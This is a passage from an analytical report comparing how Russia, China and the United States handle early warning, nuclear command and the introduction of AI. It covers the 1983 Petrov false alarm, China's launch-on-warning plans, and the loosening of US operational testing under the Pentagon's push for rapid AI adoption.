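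The satellites watched American missile fields from a low angle so that a rising rocket would stand out against dark space and less sunlight would reach the sensors from clouds below. But shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and a missile field in Montana lined up. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors. The software couldn't distinguish it from the glow of rocket exhaust, and reported one launch, then another, and eventually five.

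Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of checking such warnings. He believed that the United States would begin a war with a massive strike, so an attack with five missiles made no sense to him. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he distrusted the satellites, and that the more reliable ground radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He judged the alarm false. Two of his reasons came from outside the satellite system, so a program with only the satellite data could not have used them.

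It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig's website, published notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet military-industrial official, who wrote that the leadership could order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. By this account, the warning on Petrov's screen would not have led to a launch. But Korobushin told Hines that the main aim had been a system able to launch as soon as it detected an attack. By his figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact and an order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so the missiles could leave in time even if the leaders took ten minutes to decide.

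Surikov gave a third answer, that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first. Podvig's view fits the equipment better. The Soviet Union couldn't count on two types of sensor both detecting an attack, so it had good reason not to rely entirely on a quick decision. Korobushin may have been describing what the forces could do and Khromov what the rules allowed, though leaders might have changed those rules in a crisis.

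### Did competition cut testing short?

Petrov believed that the military had rushed Oko into service with flaws, and that investigators blamed him to avoid admitting it. He had a personal stake in this explanation, but the satellites' record supports part of it, since the military declared the system ready while it was still failing often.

The case that the Soviet Union rushed Oko to keep up with the United States is weaker. Ten years passed between the first launch and combat duty, and Podvig describes delays rather than haste. Rivalry with the United States drove the programme, and Soviet fear grew as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. But ordinary bureaucracy could have produced the same result. Soviet decrees usually set the main stages of a weapons project in advance, down to the quarter, so managers had deadlines whatever the Americans were doing. No public document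 records anyone skipping a test of Oko to keep up.

More testing might not have found the fault. Cosmos 1382 had been in orbit since June 1982 and had already passed one autumn equinox, when the sun lines up this way, without causing a known alarm of this kind. The error also required certain cloud conditions. The system was brittle, though it was built long before modern machine learning. As a remedy, according to Forden and colleagues, the Soviets apparently used a satellite in a different orbit from 1984 to get a second view of the missile fields, so that the sun could never blind both satellites at once.

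### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Putin unveiled two nuclear-powered weapons in March 2018 and presented them as an answer to American missile defence. Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle, released by a submarine, that could cross an ocean to attack a coast. Burevestnik is a low-flying cruise missile. Its small reactor could in principle keep it in the air for many hours and let it approach from any direction. Both weapons avoid existing American interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles that arc through space.

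Current American defences are too small for Russia to need either weapon for retaliation. The weapons make more sense as insurance against better future defences or a disarming strike that leaves Russia with only a few missiles. They also have political uses. In December 2025, the state news agency TASS reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov had called them "a powerful signal".

Russia announced tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Three days later, Putin said Poseidon had left a submarine and run on its own reactor. By December, Ryabkov was saying both had passed their trials. These are official claims, and governments have a reason to exaggerate such results.

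On 8 August 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa test range on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. An American diplomat later told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which outside experts took to be Burevestnik. Russian officials said only that the team had been working on a power source that used radioactive material. The accident is good evidence that Russia will accept physical danger to develop these weapons, but it offers little evidence about how Russia treats software, because nobody has linked the explosion to a computer error.

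TASS calls Poseidon an "autonomous underwater vehicle". Because radio signals barely penetrate seawater, it would have to hold its course and depth for a long time with little or no outside help. Burevestnik would have to follow the terrain and correct its position over thousands of kilometres. Neither task requires modern AI. For decades, cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the ground below them with stored maps. Russia has not published details of either weapon's guidance.

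A vehicle's ability to steer itself is also separate from the authority to launch it. A person can order Poseidon to leave its submarine and the vehicle can then steer itself, just as a ballistic missile guides itself once an officer has fired it. Nothing in the public record suggests that Poseidon or Burevestnik could start an attack on its own. They are poorly suited to a hasty launch, because at the speed Gerasimov reported, Burevestnik would need more than eight hours to cover 8,000 kilometres. If leaders called off the war during that journey, they would need to contact the weapon, and Russia hasn't said whether they could.

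### Modern AI in Russian nuclear command

There is very little public evidence that Russia uses machine learning in NC3. The officers who wrote about Kosvinsky Kamen described automation, a word Soviet engineers were already using in the 1970s, and the purchases that The Insider lists are mostly construction materials, power equipment and ventilation. Secret software would not appear in such records, so they are only weak evidence that there is none. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin had told officials that year to keep upgrading nuclear command systems however modern they already were, but this instruction is too vague to show whether he meant machine learning.

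The missile forces' drone fleet more than doubled in 2025, their commander, Sergey Karakayev, said, according to TASS's *Russia's Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs*. He described reconnaissance, support and strike missions. Some of these drones may use AI to recognise objects or navigate, but that would not put AI in the launch chain.

If Russia does add machine learning, missile warning is a likely place for it. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, a warning with enough signs of an attack might already pass automatically to the highest levels, without officers first confirming it. A classifier could replace or refine this simple rule, but it would need good sensor data, which Russia may be short of. In December 2025, Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one early-warning satellite appeared to be working, although he later posted that the satellites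 "may not be dead yet". Having fewer satellites would give Russia more reason to use such software but would also make the software less reliable.

Western sanctions since 2022 have made advanced chips harder and more expensive for Russia to get, though many still arrive through other countries. Limited access to chips would slow work on large language models more than work on a warning classifier, which needs far less computing power. Russian engineers could also start from models that foreign companies have released publicly, but a ministry that fears hidden faults might not trust them.

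The war in Ukraine also takes money and people. In *Why Russia's Nuclear Forces Are No Longer Being Updated*, Starchak (2025) found that the defence industry had turned towards conventional weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the share of modern weapons in the missile forces rose only from 88% to 90% in 2025, after Russia had missed a 2024 deadline to finish replacing its Soviet-era weapons. It adds that Putin seems more interested in new systems such as Poseidon and Burevestnik than worried about the delay. A government with these priorities might want cheap software to make up for delayed hardware, or it might never develop the software, and the available evidence doesn't favour either possibility.

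### Weakness and caution

Russia is often the main example for the argument that a weaker state will accept unsafe systems to keep up. Oko, Nyonoksa and Surikov's trigger all fit this argument to some extent. The trigger was an automatic launch system that capable engineers designed and senior officials approved because they feared an American first strike.

But Akhromeyev rejected the automatic trigger sometime after September 1984, near the height of that fear. If frightened states reliably chose automation, the Soviet Union should have done so then. It relied instead on hardened bunkers and on officers with authority to act if the leaders were gone. American pre-delegation was similar, though by Blair's account it used fewer devices and gave more people the power to launch.

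Soviet designers also built in checks on their own leaders. Normally the system would transmit a launch order only after the warning network sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leadership would have had to order someone to create that signal by hand. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, this required both the supreme commander and the defence minister. A leader who wants to make such decisions himself has reason to dislike a machine that could make them for him. Putin's centralised rule probably strengthens that reason, though his private views on automation are unknown.

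People further down the chain of command have also caught errors. Podvig retells a story from Yarynich in which the missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. One division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error. A fully automatic system would have needed another way to detect the mistake.

Nearly all accounts agree that, as a further safeguard, leaders would let the system act without them only in a crisis or after a warning. This safeguard depends on what leaders consider a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who sat in on Korobushin's interview, said his department had regarded all of the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. A president who took the same view could leave the authority in place for years. During that time, a false detection of nuclear explosions combined with a communications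 failure would be enough to pass the decision to the officers in the bunker, or to a circuit if someone had switched the system to automatic.

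## China: faster warning under central control

The Soviet Union and the United States built systems that could support a launch within minutes. China kept few nuclear warheads, stored most of them apart from their missiles, and promised never to use them first, so it had little need for fast warning. But China is now building satellites, radars and silos that would let it respond while an enemy's missiles were still in flight, which gives it a new use for software that can assess an alarm quickly.

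### A larger force, mostly in storage

Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, puts the Chinese arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States, and at about 620 today. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reaches the same total, made up roughly as follows:

| Type of weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in new silos | 320 | 150 |
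| Liquid-fuel intercontinental missiles | 23 | 71 |
| Intercontinental missiles on mobile launchers | 132 | 188 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 300 | 100 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72 | 72 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Made for weapons not yet in service | – | 19 |

Counting silos overstates what China could fire today. The Bulletin's analysts think China has made only about half of the warheads it will assign to the 320 new silos. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) estimates that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of those silos. Most of China's warheads are still in storage. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) write that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads with its forces. They base this partly on what American officials have told them privately, that a submarine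 on patrol may carry some.

The Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and Korda's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025, so China would have to add more than 75 a year from 2026 to the end of 2030 to reach that total. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, objects that the Department gave no figure for 2025 and has underestimated China's growth before. The second objection has some merit. In 2020 the Department put the arsenal in the low 200s and expected it to double in ten years, but by its own count the arsenal roughly tripled in four. Part of that rise may be due to a first count that was too low, since Zhang's figure for 2019 is 290.

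### Early warning counterstrike

China's version of launch on warning is called "early warning counterstrike". According to the US Department of Defense, China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars, which can detect missiles thousands of kilometres away, can then probably confirm the alert and add detail. In December 2024, China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to in a real counterstrike. War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, reports that China has at least three warning satellites and mentions Russian assistance.

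Suppose an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach China, and Chinese forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order, as American forces do. If the alert arrives after 3 or 4 minutes, officers have 11 to 22 minutes to assess it, reach the leaders and get a decision. Some of this time passes before the missile climbs into radar view and radars can confirm the alert. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave much less time.

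Nobody could match satellite and radar tracks by hand in those minutes, so some automation is unavoidable. Rule-based software can do much of the matching, as it does in the United States. Machine learning is more tempting for doubtful cases, such as a faint heat signal or a weapon that manoeuvres instead of following a predictable arc. But China's satellites are new, so its engineers have few records of the harmless events that might cause false alarms. Soviet early-warning satellites produced a false alarm in 1983, five years after they began limited operations.

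Hsieh, an analyst in Taipei, warned in a report broadcast by the American public radio station WLRN (2026) that launch on warning would leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of war by miscalculation. Launch on warning also complicates China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), a government white paper, repeats the promise but also lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building.

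Launching on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge as long as the warning is correct, because the enemy has already launched a nuclear attack. If the warning is false, China would use nuclear weapons first while its leaders believed they were keeping the pledge. They could make the same mistake if the incoming missiles carried conventional warheads, since satellites and radars cannot reliably distinguish these from nuclear ones. A state that waits for a nuclear explosion on its territory avoids both errors, but it may lose many of its missiles.

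### What "intelligentised warfare" means

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation in stages. "Informatisation" means fighting with networks and shared data, and "intelligentisation" means building AI and automation into the whole force. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) explains that the PLA wants to pursue both at once and has made 2035 a milestone for modernisation.

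Most of the benefits of AI that Yuan finds in Chinese writing involve helping commanders, for instance by processing data faster, simulating the enemy's forces or rehearsing a campaign. The PLA's main concept for a war with the United States, "multi-domain precision warfare", likewise relies on AI to sort large amounts of information so that commanders can find and attack weak points quickly. Chinese authors often borrow an American description of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A March 2026 article by Li Teng and colleagues, which Yuan quotes, calls for intelligent sensing, judgement, decision-making and action, which, read literally, would let a machine make the decision.

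Chinese writing on AI in nuclear warning is mostly about other countries. Yuan describes analysts who follow how foreign powers, including the United States and Russia, might use AI in early warning, nuclear command and more autonomous missile launchers. Some Chinese authors also make a general case for using AI. In 2022 Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued that it could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the chance of misjudgement. China's doctrine calls for AI throughout the armed forces, which makes its use in missile warning fairly likely but doesn't show what engineers have installed.

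### Contracts, experiments and the nuclear link

The fullest public survey is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It draws on procurement contracts, technical journals and news reports. The table lists the Chinese work from the survey that is most relevant to nuclear forces or language models, and how strongly each item is linked to nuclear forces.

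| Reported work | Link to nuclear forces |
|---|---|
| From 2015, a state missile company worked on deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars | Inferred, because missile warning involves similar tasks |
| The Air Force Early Warning Academy worked on AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders | Fairly close, because such gliders can carry nuclear warheads, but this is research |
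| An AI-equipped satellite tracked an American aircraft carrier in 2022 | Inferred, because similar software might help find nuclear forces |
| The laboratory that develops China's nuclear weapons published research using deep learning and generative AI | Direct for the laboratory, but unrelated to command or warning |
| Military researchers connected an experimental system to the language models Ernie Bot and Spark | None shown |
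| The PLA uses the language model DeepSeek for non-combat support | None shown |

Some of these records are easy to overinterpret. In 2020, for example, a PLA unit ordered an AI-based "early warning platform" from the company EverSec, but the platform was meant to detect cyberattacks, not missiles.

The experiment with Ernie Bot and Spark was meant to teach the military system about unpredictable human enemies. This is a conventional planning task, but its results could affect a nuclear crisis because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. A model that misjudged how an enemy would react to a conventional DF-26 strike could contribute to nuclear escalation without being part of nuclear command. This is an inference from the missile's ability to carry either warhead, and no public source reports that the PLA uses a language model this way.

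Saalman's summary makes stronger claims than the evidence in the chapters supports. It states that China "has integrated" precision guidance into the DF-26 and better decision-making into two bombers. In the chapter on China, which discusses systems with the "strongest potential" for AI, AI "would" help the DF-26 hit moving ships, and the bombers "may" include some AI. One of the bombers, the H-20, isn't operational yet, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists doesn't expect it until about 2030.

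Secondary accounts have added errors. Nazir and Imtiaz's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* cites Saalman's SIPRI analysis as documenting Chinese use of AI to manage warships and of language models to evaluate threats, but Saalman lists both under India. A third item they cite, uncrewed systems for surveillance and attack, does appear under China. Kristensen and Korda cite the same analysis for a much less alarming view, that nuclear-armed states use AI mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. They fairly call this an assumption. Saalman's evidence shows wide Chinese military interest in AI, but it can't show whether a Chinese missile-warning centre uses a learned model.

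### Reasons to accept flawed software

China has a plausible motive to accept some risk. Zhang argues from Chinese-language sources that its leaders have always sized their nuclear force against whichever country they saw as the main threat. In 1958 Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities, judged this sufficient and stopped building. That force could do almost nothing against the United States, which was then close to being an ally. After 2011, China's leaders began to treat the United States as their chief opponent. In 2015–16 they decided the size of a new force, mostly because they worried that American precision strikes and missile defences could prevent retaliation.

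A rough calculation shows why firing quickly might appeal to Chinese planners. If China had 100 loaded silos and an American attack had a 90% chance of destroying each one, about 10 missiles would survive, each with a single warhead. By pimpale's estimate, existing American interceptors could engage 11 warheads. If China fired on warning, up to 100 missiles could launch before the attack arrived. The real difference would be smaller, because some mobile launchers and submarines would probably survive too. But China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so many of the surviving launchers might have nothing to fire at first.

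A second motive is the hope of leapfrogging a stronger military, which Chinese writers call "overtaking on the curve". Yuan reports a belief that AI offers both this chance to catch up and first-mover advantages, and judges that China hasn't overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap rapidly. The hope is easier to justify for drones or tracking ships, where a better system can win battles, than for missile warning, where being ahead of the United States would gain China little.

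China is also building its warning network and the software for it at about the same time, so its engineers have no older launch-on-warning program to test new software against. American engineers can run a new program alongside one that has worked for decades and compare the two programs' errors. Waiting until after an attack to retaliate, as China's old policy required, is safer, but it is an option only if the leadership still believes that enough missiles would survive.

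Chinese scholars have described this pressure. In a 2018 report for Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if a disarming strike were not certain to succeed. They warned that the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. They linked the argument to Chinese and Russian fears that American technology for tracking mobile launchers would threaten both countries' ability to retaliate.

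### Control from the top

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs China's armed forces, holds the authority to use the country's nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping chairs it. Saalman cites a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre, which found that in a nuclear campaign the Commission would most likely send orders straight to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands. Because the Party keeps such close control over nuclear use, it has good reason not to delegate the decision to a computer or to the engineers who would program one.

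Central control gives China more reason to automate the steps before a launch decision. If officers in the field can't fire on their own authority, the warning has to reach Beijing and the order has to come back before the missiles land. The Central Military Commission could save time by delegating launch authority, but if it is unwilling to do that, it has to speed up detection and assessment instead.

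Xi's distrust of his officers may add to this. The US Department of Defense reports that his anticorruption campaign has removed two commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and that navy and air force officers took over senior posts there in 2023. Horowitz and colleagues suggested that a ruler who fears his own military might prefer automated launch. In China's case, distrust seems a better reason to have software send warnings directly to the leadership than to let it launch missiles, since a leader who doubts that his generals bought working missiles may also doubt their software. Mennesson and Harjani add that it is unclear whether the nuclear scientists who argued for restraint in the past can still influence such a centralised leadership.

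Another reason for caution is that the PLA hasn't fought a war in decades and has never fought with its present equipment or organisation. It tries to compensate with quantitative war games and with units trained to imitate American forces. According to the Department, it is almost certainly using AI to improve the war games. A model trained on these exercises would reflect Chinese officers' beliefs about how American forces fight, which may be wrong.

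### Chinese worries about unreliable AI

Chinese authors have openly discussed most of the weaknesses that concern Western ones. Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, has warned that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system in an emergency. Yuan finds warnings that biased or insufficient data could cause AI to misjudge a situation, that an attacker could manipulate it, and that pre-emptive nuclear use could result. Yuan also cites an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, when discussing whether an AI system could become a single point of failure in nuclear command.

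Western discussions often leave out a Chinese argument about AI's opacity. Neither an officer nor the rival can tell why the officer's AI gave an answer, so neither government can predict what the other's system will do in a crisis. Even a state that had tested its own software well would gain little reassurance if it knew nothing about the other side's.

Chen and Zhu also considered that a state that feared for its retaliatory forces could attack or mislead the enemy's sensors, possibly with the help of AI. This would help protect its hidden missiles, but they acknowledged that it would also make misjudgement and accidental escalation more likely. A rival that knows its data may be false might assume the worst about what it can't see.

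These writings show that the risks are well known in China and that authors can discuss them in public, but they are weaker evidence of what the PLA does. Saalman notes that the Chinese literature draws heavily on Western work, so some of the agreement may be repetition. Many authors also worry more about American AI finding Chinese missiles than about Chinese AI making mistakes. Scholars can freely criticise the American use of AI, while criticism of a real Chinese warning system would probably be secret.

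### Secrecy and neglect

Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, explains Chinese secrecy as part of an arms control tradition that developed because China was the weaker side. Its aims are to protect military modernisation, to build capability before offering reassurance, and to reveal little. Wu's shorter essay, *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), traces this tradition partly to the test-ban treaties. When both countries signed the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, the United States had carried out 1,050 and China only 45. Many in Beijing concluded that the great powers propose limits once they have what they need.

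Wu, who teaches at Tsinghua University, wants the tradition to change in one respect, with China going through "nuclear learning" and coming to see preventing accidental war as an interest it shares with its rivals. He thinks this is unlikely until Chinese strategists believe their forces could survive a first strike, and he asks Washington to help by limiting its offensive and defensive weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that the 2025 white paper still rejects cuts to China's arsenal.

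If Wu is right, China would keep its testing of AI secret even if the testing were excellent. Publishing how often a warning program misses missiles would also show the United States how to get past it. China's silence is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. China does share some information, and it notified the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. It has also been willing to discuss AI with the United States, both in reaching the 2024 understanding on human control and at a presidential summit in September 2026 that SIPRI (2026) describes as making progress. But it suspended bilateral arms control talks in April 2024, and before an earlier summit in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that China refused to discuss warhead numbers.

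The best evidence of neglect is corruption. The US Department of Defense thinks Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister in 2023 probably because of corruption while he was in charge of buying weapons. Officials who take bribes may also approve equipment that hasn't passed its tests, and there is no reason to think software is exempt. But no public source connects the scandals to a warning system, and the Department has an interest in how its main rival is seen.

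The record shows that China is secretive about safety, but it doesn't prove that China neglects it. The same standard should apply to the United States, which publishes far more about its nuclear policy but doesn't release the error rates of its warning software either. Mennesson and Harjani leave open whether the two governments' silence about AI in nuclear command comes from inattention or deliberate ambiguity.

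China keeps most of its warheads in storage. This is better evidence of caution than anything its scholars have written, because China can't launch a warhead in response to a false alarm if the warhead isn't on a missile. This protection will weaken if China arms its new silos in peacetime, or if it moves warheads to its missiles during a crisis, when its leaders would be most inclined to believe a false alarm.

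## The United States, Britain and France: testing rules under pressure to move fast

China can't launch a stored warhead in response to a false alarm, but the United States keeps about 400 land-based missiles armed and able to launch within minutes of an order. To prevent a mistaken launch, it relies on certification and testing, and it has published more about both than Russia or China. Since 2025 the Pentagon has cut the staff of its independent test office and ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster.

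### Modernisation and the AI that officials have named

The United States is replacing much of its NC3 equipment. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul* puts the cost at about $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The Congressional Budget Office expects all American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion over ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so NC3 makes up roughly a sixth of the total. Digital systems will replace technology from the 1980s, and the first of a new fleet of airborne command posts should reach its base in Nebraska in the early 2030s. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and Hays complains that too many organisations share responsibility for NC3 as a whole.

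Old equipment has slowed the adoption of AI. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought much of the American NC3 system was too dated to run modern AI, which gave Washington some time to decide where AI belonged. Some participants with government experience added that people who work on NC3 avoid risks. Others replied that senior leaders are often keener on AI than their subordinates.

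Officials have said openly that they want AI but have been vague about where they would use it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), in a statement that Hays quotes. This looks like some evidence of a plan to put AI directly into NC3, though Shanahan saw no such evidence, and "architecture" could mean maintenance software as easily as missile warning. Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI among the things the Pentagon is integrating while it modernises NC3, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, but he also spoke in general terms.

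In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack, but the Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

This is only partly reassuring, because Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions indirectly, through this kind of planning and intelligence work. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI could also influence them through the Pentagon's plan to connect its command networks. The plan relies on AI to interpret incoming data, and one of its five priorities is to integrate NC3. A program that officers adopted for conventional war could therefore supply information to a nuclear conference without ever having passed a test for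 nuclear use.

### Who tests, and who can waive the test

The strictest American rules protect the weapons themselves. The Pentagon calls this protection "nuclear surety", and its standards require safeguards against accidental detonation, unauthorised launch and theft. The service that owns a weapon system tests it, and safety groups that include the agency responsible for building the warheads review it. Since 1968 designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire.

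Engineers cannot test a billion warheads, so they reach a one-in-a-billion figure by combining safeguards that fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 cases will all fail together once in a billion. This method works for switches and locks that an engineer can trace part by part, but it is much harder to justify for trained models, which may share a fault that nobody knows about. Meeting the figure also does not protect against false alarms, because a president misled by a faulty warning could order the launch of a warhead whose safeguards all work. Warning systems have their own certification, which Hays describes as a poor fit for shifting data sources and AI.

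Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves and some less autonomous ones. Under the 2023 version, the armed services must show in realistic tests that such a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are unlikely to cause unintended attacks. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again. Many of these weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins and again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review, except for its legal part, when the military need is urgent.

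The directive would probably apply to a nuclear weapon that chose its own target. But it doesn't cover a program that raises a missile alarm or drafts options for the president, because such a program isn't a weapon.

Congress took a broader approach in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. In the wording Hays quotes, AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Those safeguards include checking that an order is genuine and requiring human action before anyone can carry out a presidential decision. The section is a statement of policy that sets no error rate and makes nobody responsible for testing.

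The last of the main rules is the law on operational testing, which checks whether a weapon works in realistic combat conditions.

| Rule | Who tests | Standard | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear surety | The service that owns the system, with outside safety reviews | Safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use | The president or the Secretary of Defense, depending on who issued the requirement |
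| Directive 3000.09 | The armed services | Works as expected in realistic conditions, with little risk of unintended attacks | The Deputy Secretary can waive most of the senior review |
| Section 1638 | Nobody specified | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards | Congress |
| Operational testing law | The armed services, overseen by an independent Pentagon office | Effective and suitable in combat | Congress, though the Pentagon controls the office's staffing |

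None of these rules gives a public limit on how often AI in a missile-warning system may be wrong. A classified limit may exist.

### Fewer independent testers

The independent office is the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983, after troops in Vietnam suffered from malfunctioning M16 rifles and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Congress gave the job of judging weapons to people who were not responsible for buying them.

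On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that redundant work was affecting the Department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. He didn't discuss the risk of missing a fault or mention nuclear weapons or any rival country.

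The cuts affected nuclear systems anyway. DOT&E's *Oversight List* for September 2024 included the new nuclear missiles, bomber and submarine, the new airborne command post, a presidential conferencing system and several missile-warning programmes. In August 2025 the office removed nearly 100 programmes from its list. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) names four of the removed programmes that help detect or track missiles, including the upgraded early-warning radars and a project to help satellite warning survive an attack.

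The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted the posts in each part of the test office. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 14 civilian posts in the part covering space and strategic warfare before the memo, 3 in June 2025 and 9 in January 2026. The recovery may be smaller than it looks. The January figures for the whole office add up to 45, exactly the total Hegseth allowed for civilian and military staff combined, so some of the nine listed as civilian may be military officers.

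According to GAO, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. A second letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Staff also lost access to a contractor-managed central store of test data for about two months.

Warren and her co-signatories are political opponents of Hegseth, but the auditors' findings support their main complaint. The armed services still run their own tests of the missile-warning programmes, but the programmes have lost a check by people with no stake in finishing on time. The auditors found several reasons for the shorter list, and some of the programmes were also fairly mature.

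New software can also avoid that check by taking a faster route to service. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main fast track, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told the auditors that the services might be using such routes to avoid required tests. At least one part of the nuclear warning system has also taken a faster route. The 2024 oversight list describes the ground system for new missile-warning satellites as a rapid prototype, although the office was overseeing it.

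Outsiders can now see less of the office's work because, by the end of July 2026, it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. As recently as May, the site had listed every report since 2000, according to the watchdog group POGO. Those reports were partly why American testing was easier to judge than Russian or Chinese testing.

### Speed as policy

Hegseth was much more explicit about rivals in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. (The name is a secondary title for the Department of Defense.) He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

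Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes testing and certification. This could mean clearing obstacles to getting tests done, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing itself as one of the obstacles.

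The 30-day target leaves little time to test a model. A team that ran one trial every second for 30 days would complete about 2.6 million trials, just short of the 3 million error-free trials needed to show an error rate below one in a million. The count would restart with each new model. Language model trials also take much longer than a second each to score, and some cannot be scored at all.

Hegseth's orders do not mention nuclear systems or exempt them, though a classified annex may do either. Some of the orders plainly apply to the people who run nuclear forces. Every combatant command, including Strategic Command, had to choose at least three AI projects to accelerate and appoint someone to lead AI integration. Commands whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. Strategic Command could meet these requirements with logistics and office software, and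 no public record shows that it chose anything closer to a launch decision.

The board's power to waive rules matters more. Directive 3000.09 and many of the detailed rules on nuclear surety are Pentagon policy, not law, so the board could in principle waive parts of them, though it presumably couldn't override a presidential directive. The board can't waive Section 1638, but that section contains no testing requirement. The official who runs the board is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The Deputy Secretary, who can waive that approval, receives monthly reports on how fast projects are moving. The officials who could waive a nuclear requirement are therefore under orders to move quickly, though none of this proves that anyone has waived one.

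Hegseth gives the race as his reason for loosening American standards on military AI in general, which is direct evidence that competition is driving the change. The evidence on nuclear systems is weaker. Missile-warning programmes lost independent oversight, but the stated reasons were efficiency and speed, and this might have happened without competition from China. No comparable Chinese or Russian order is public, which may reflect greater caution or just greater secrecy.

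### Two false alarms at NORAD

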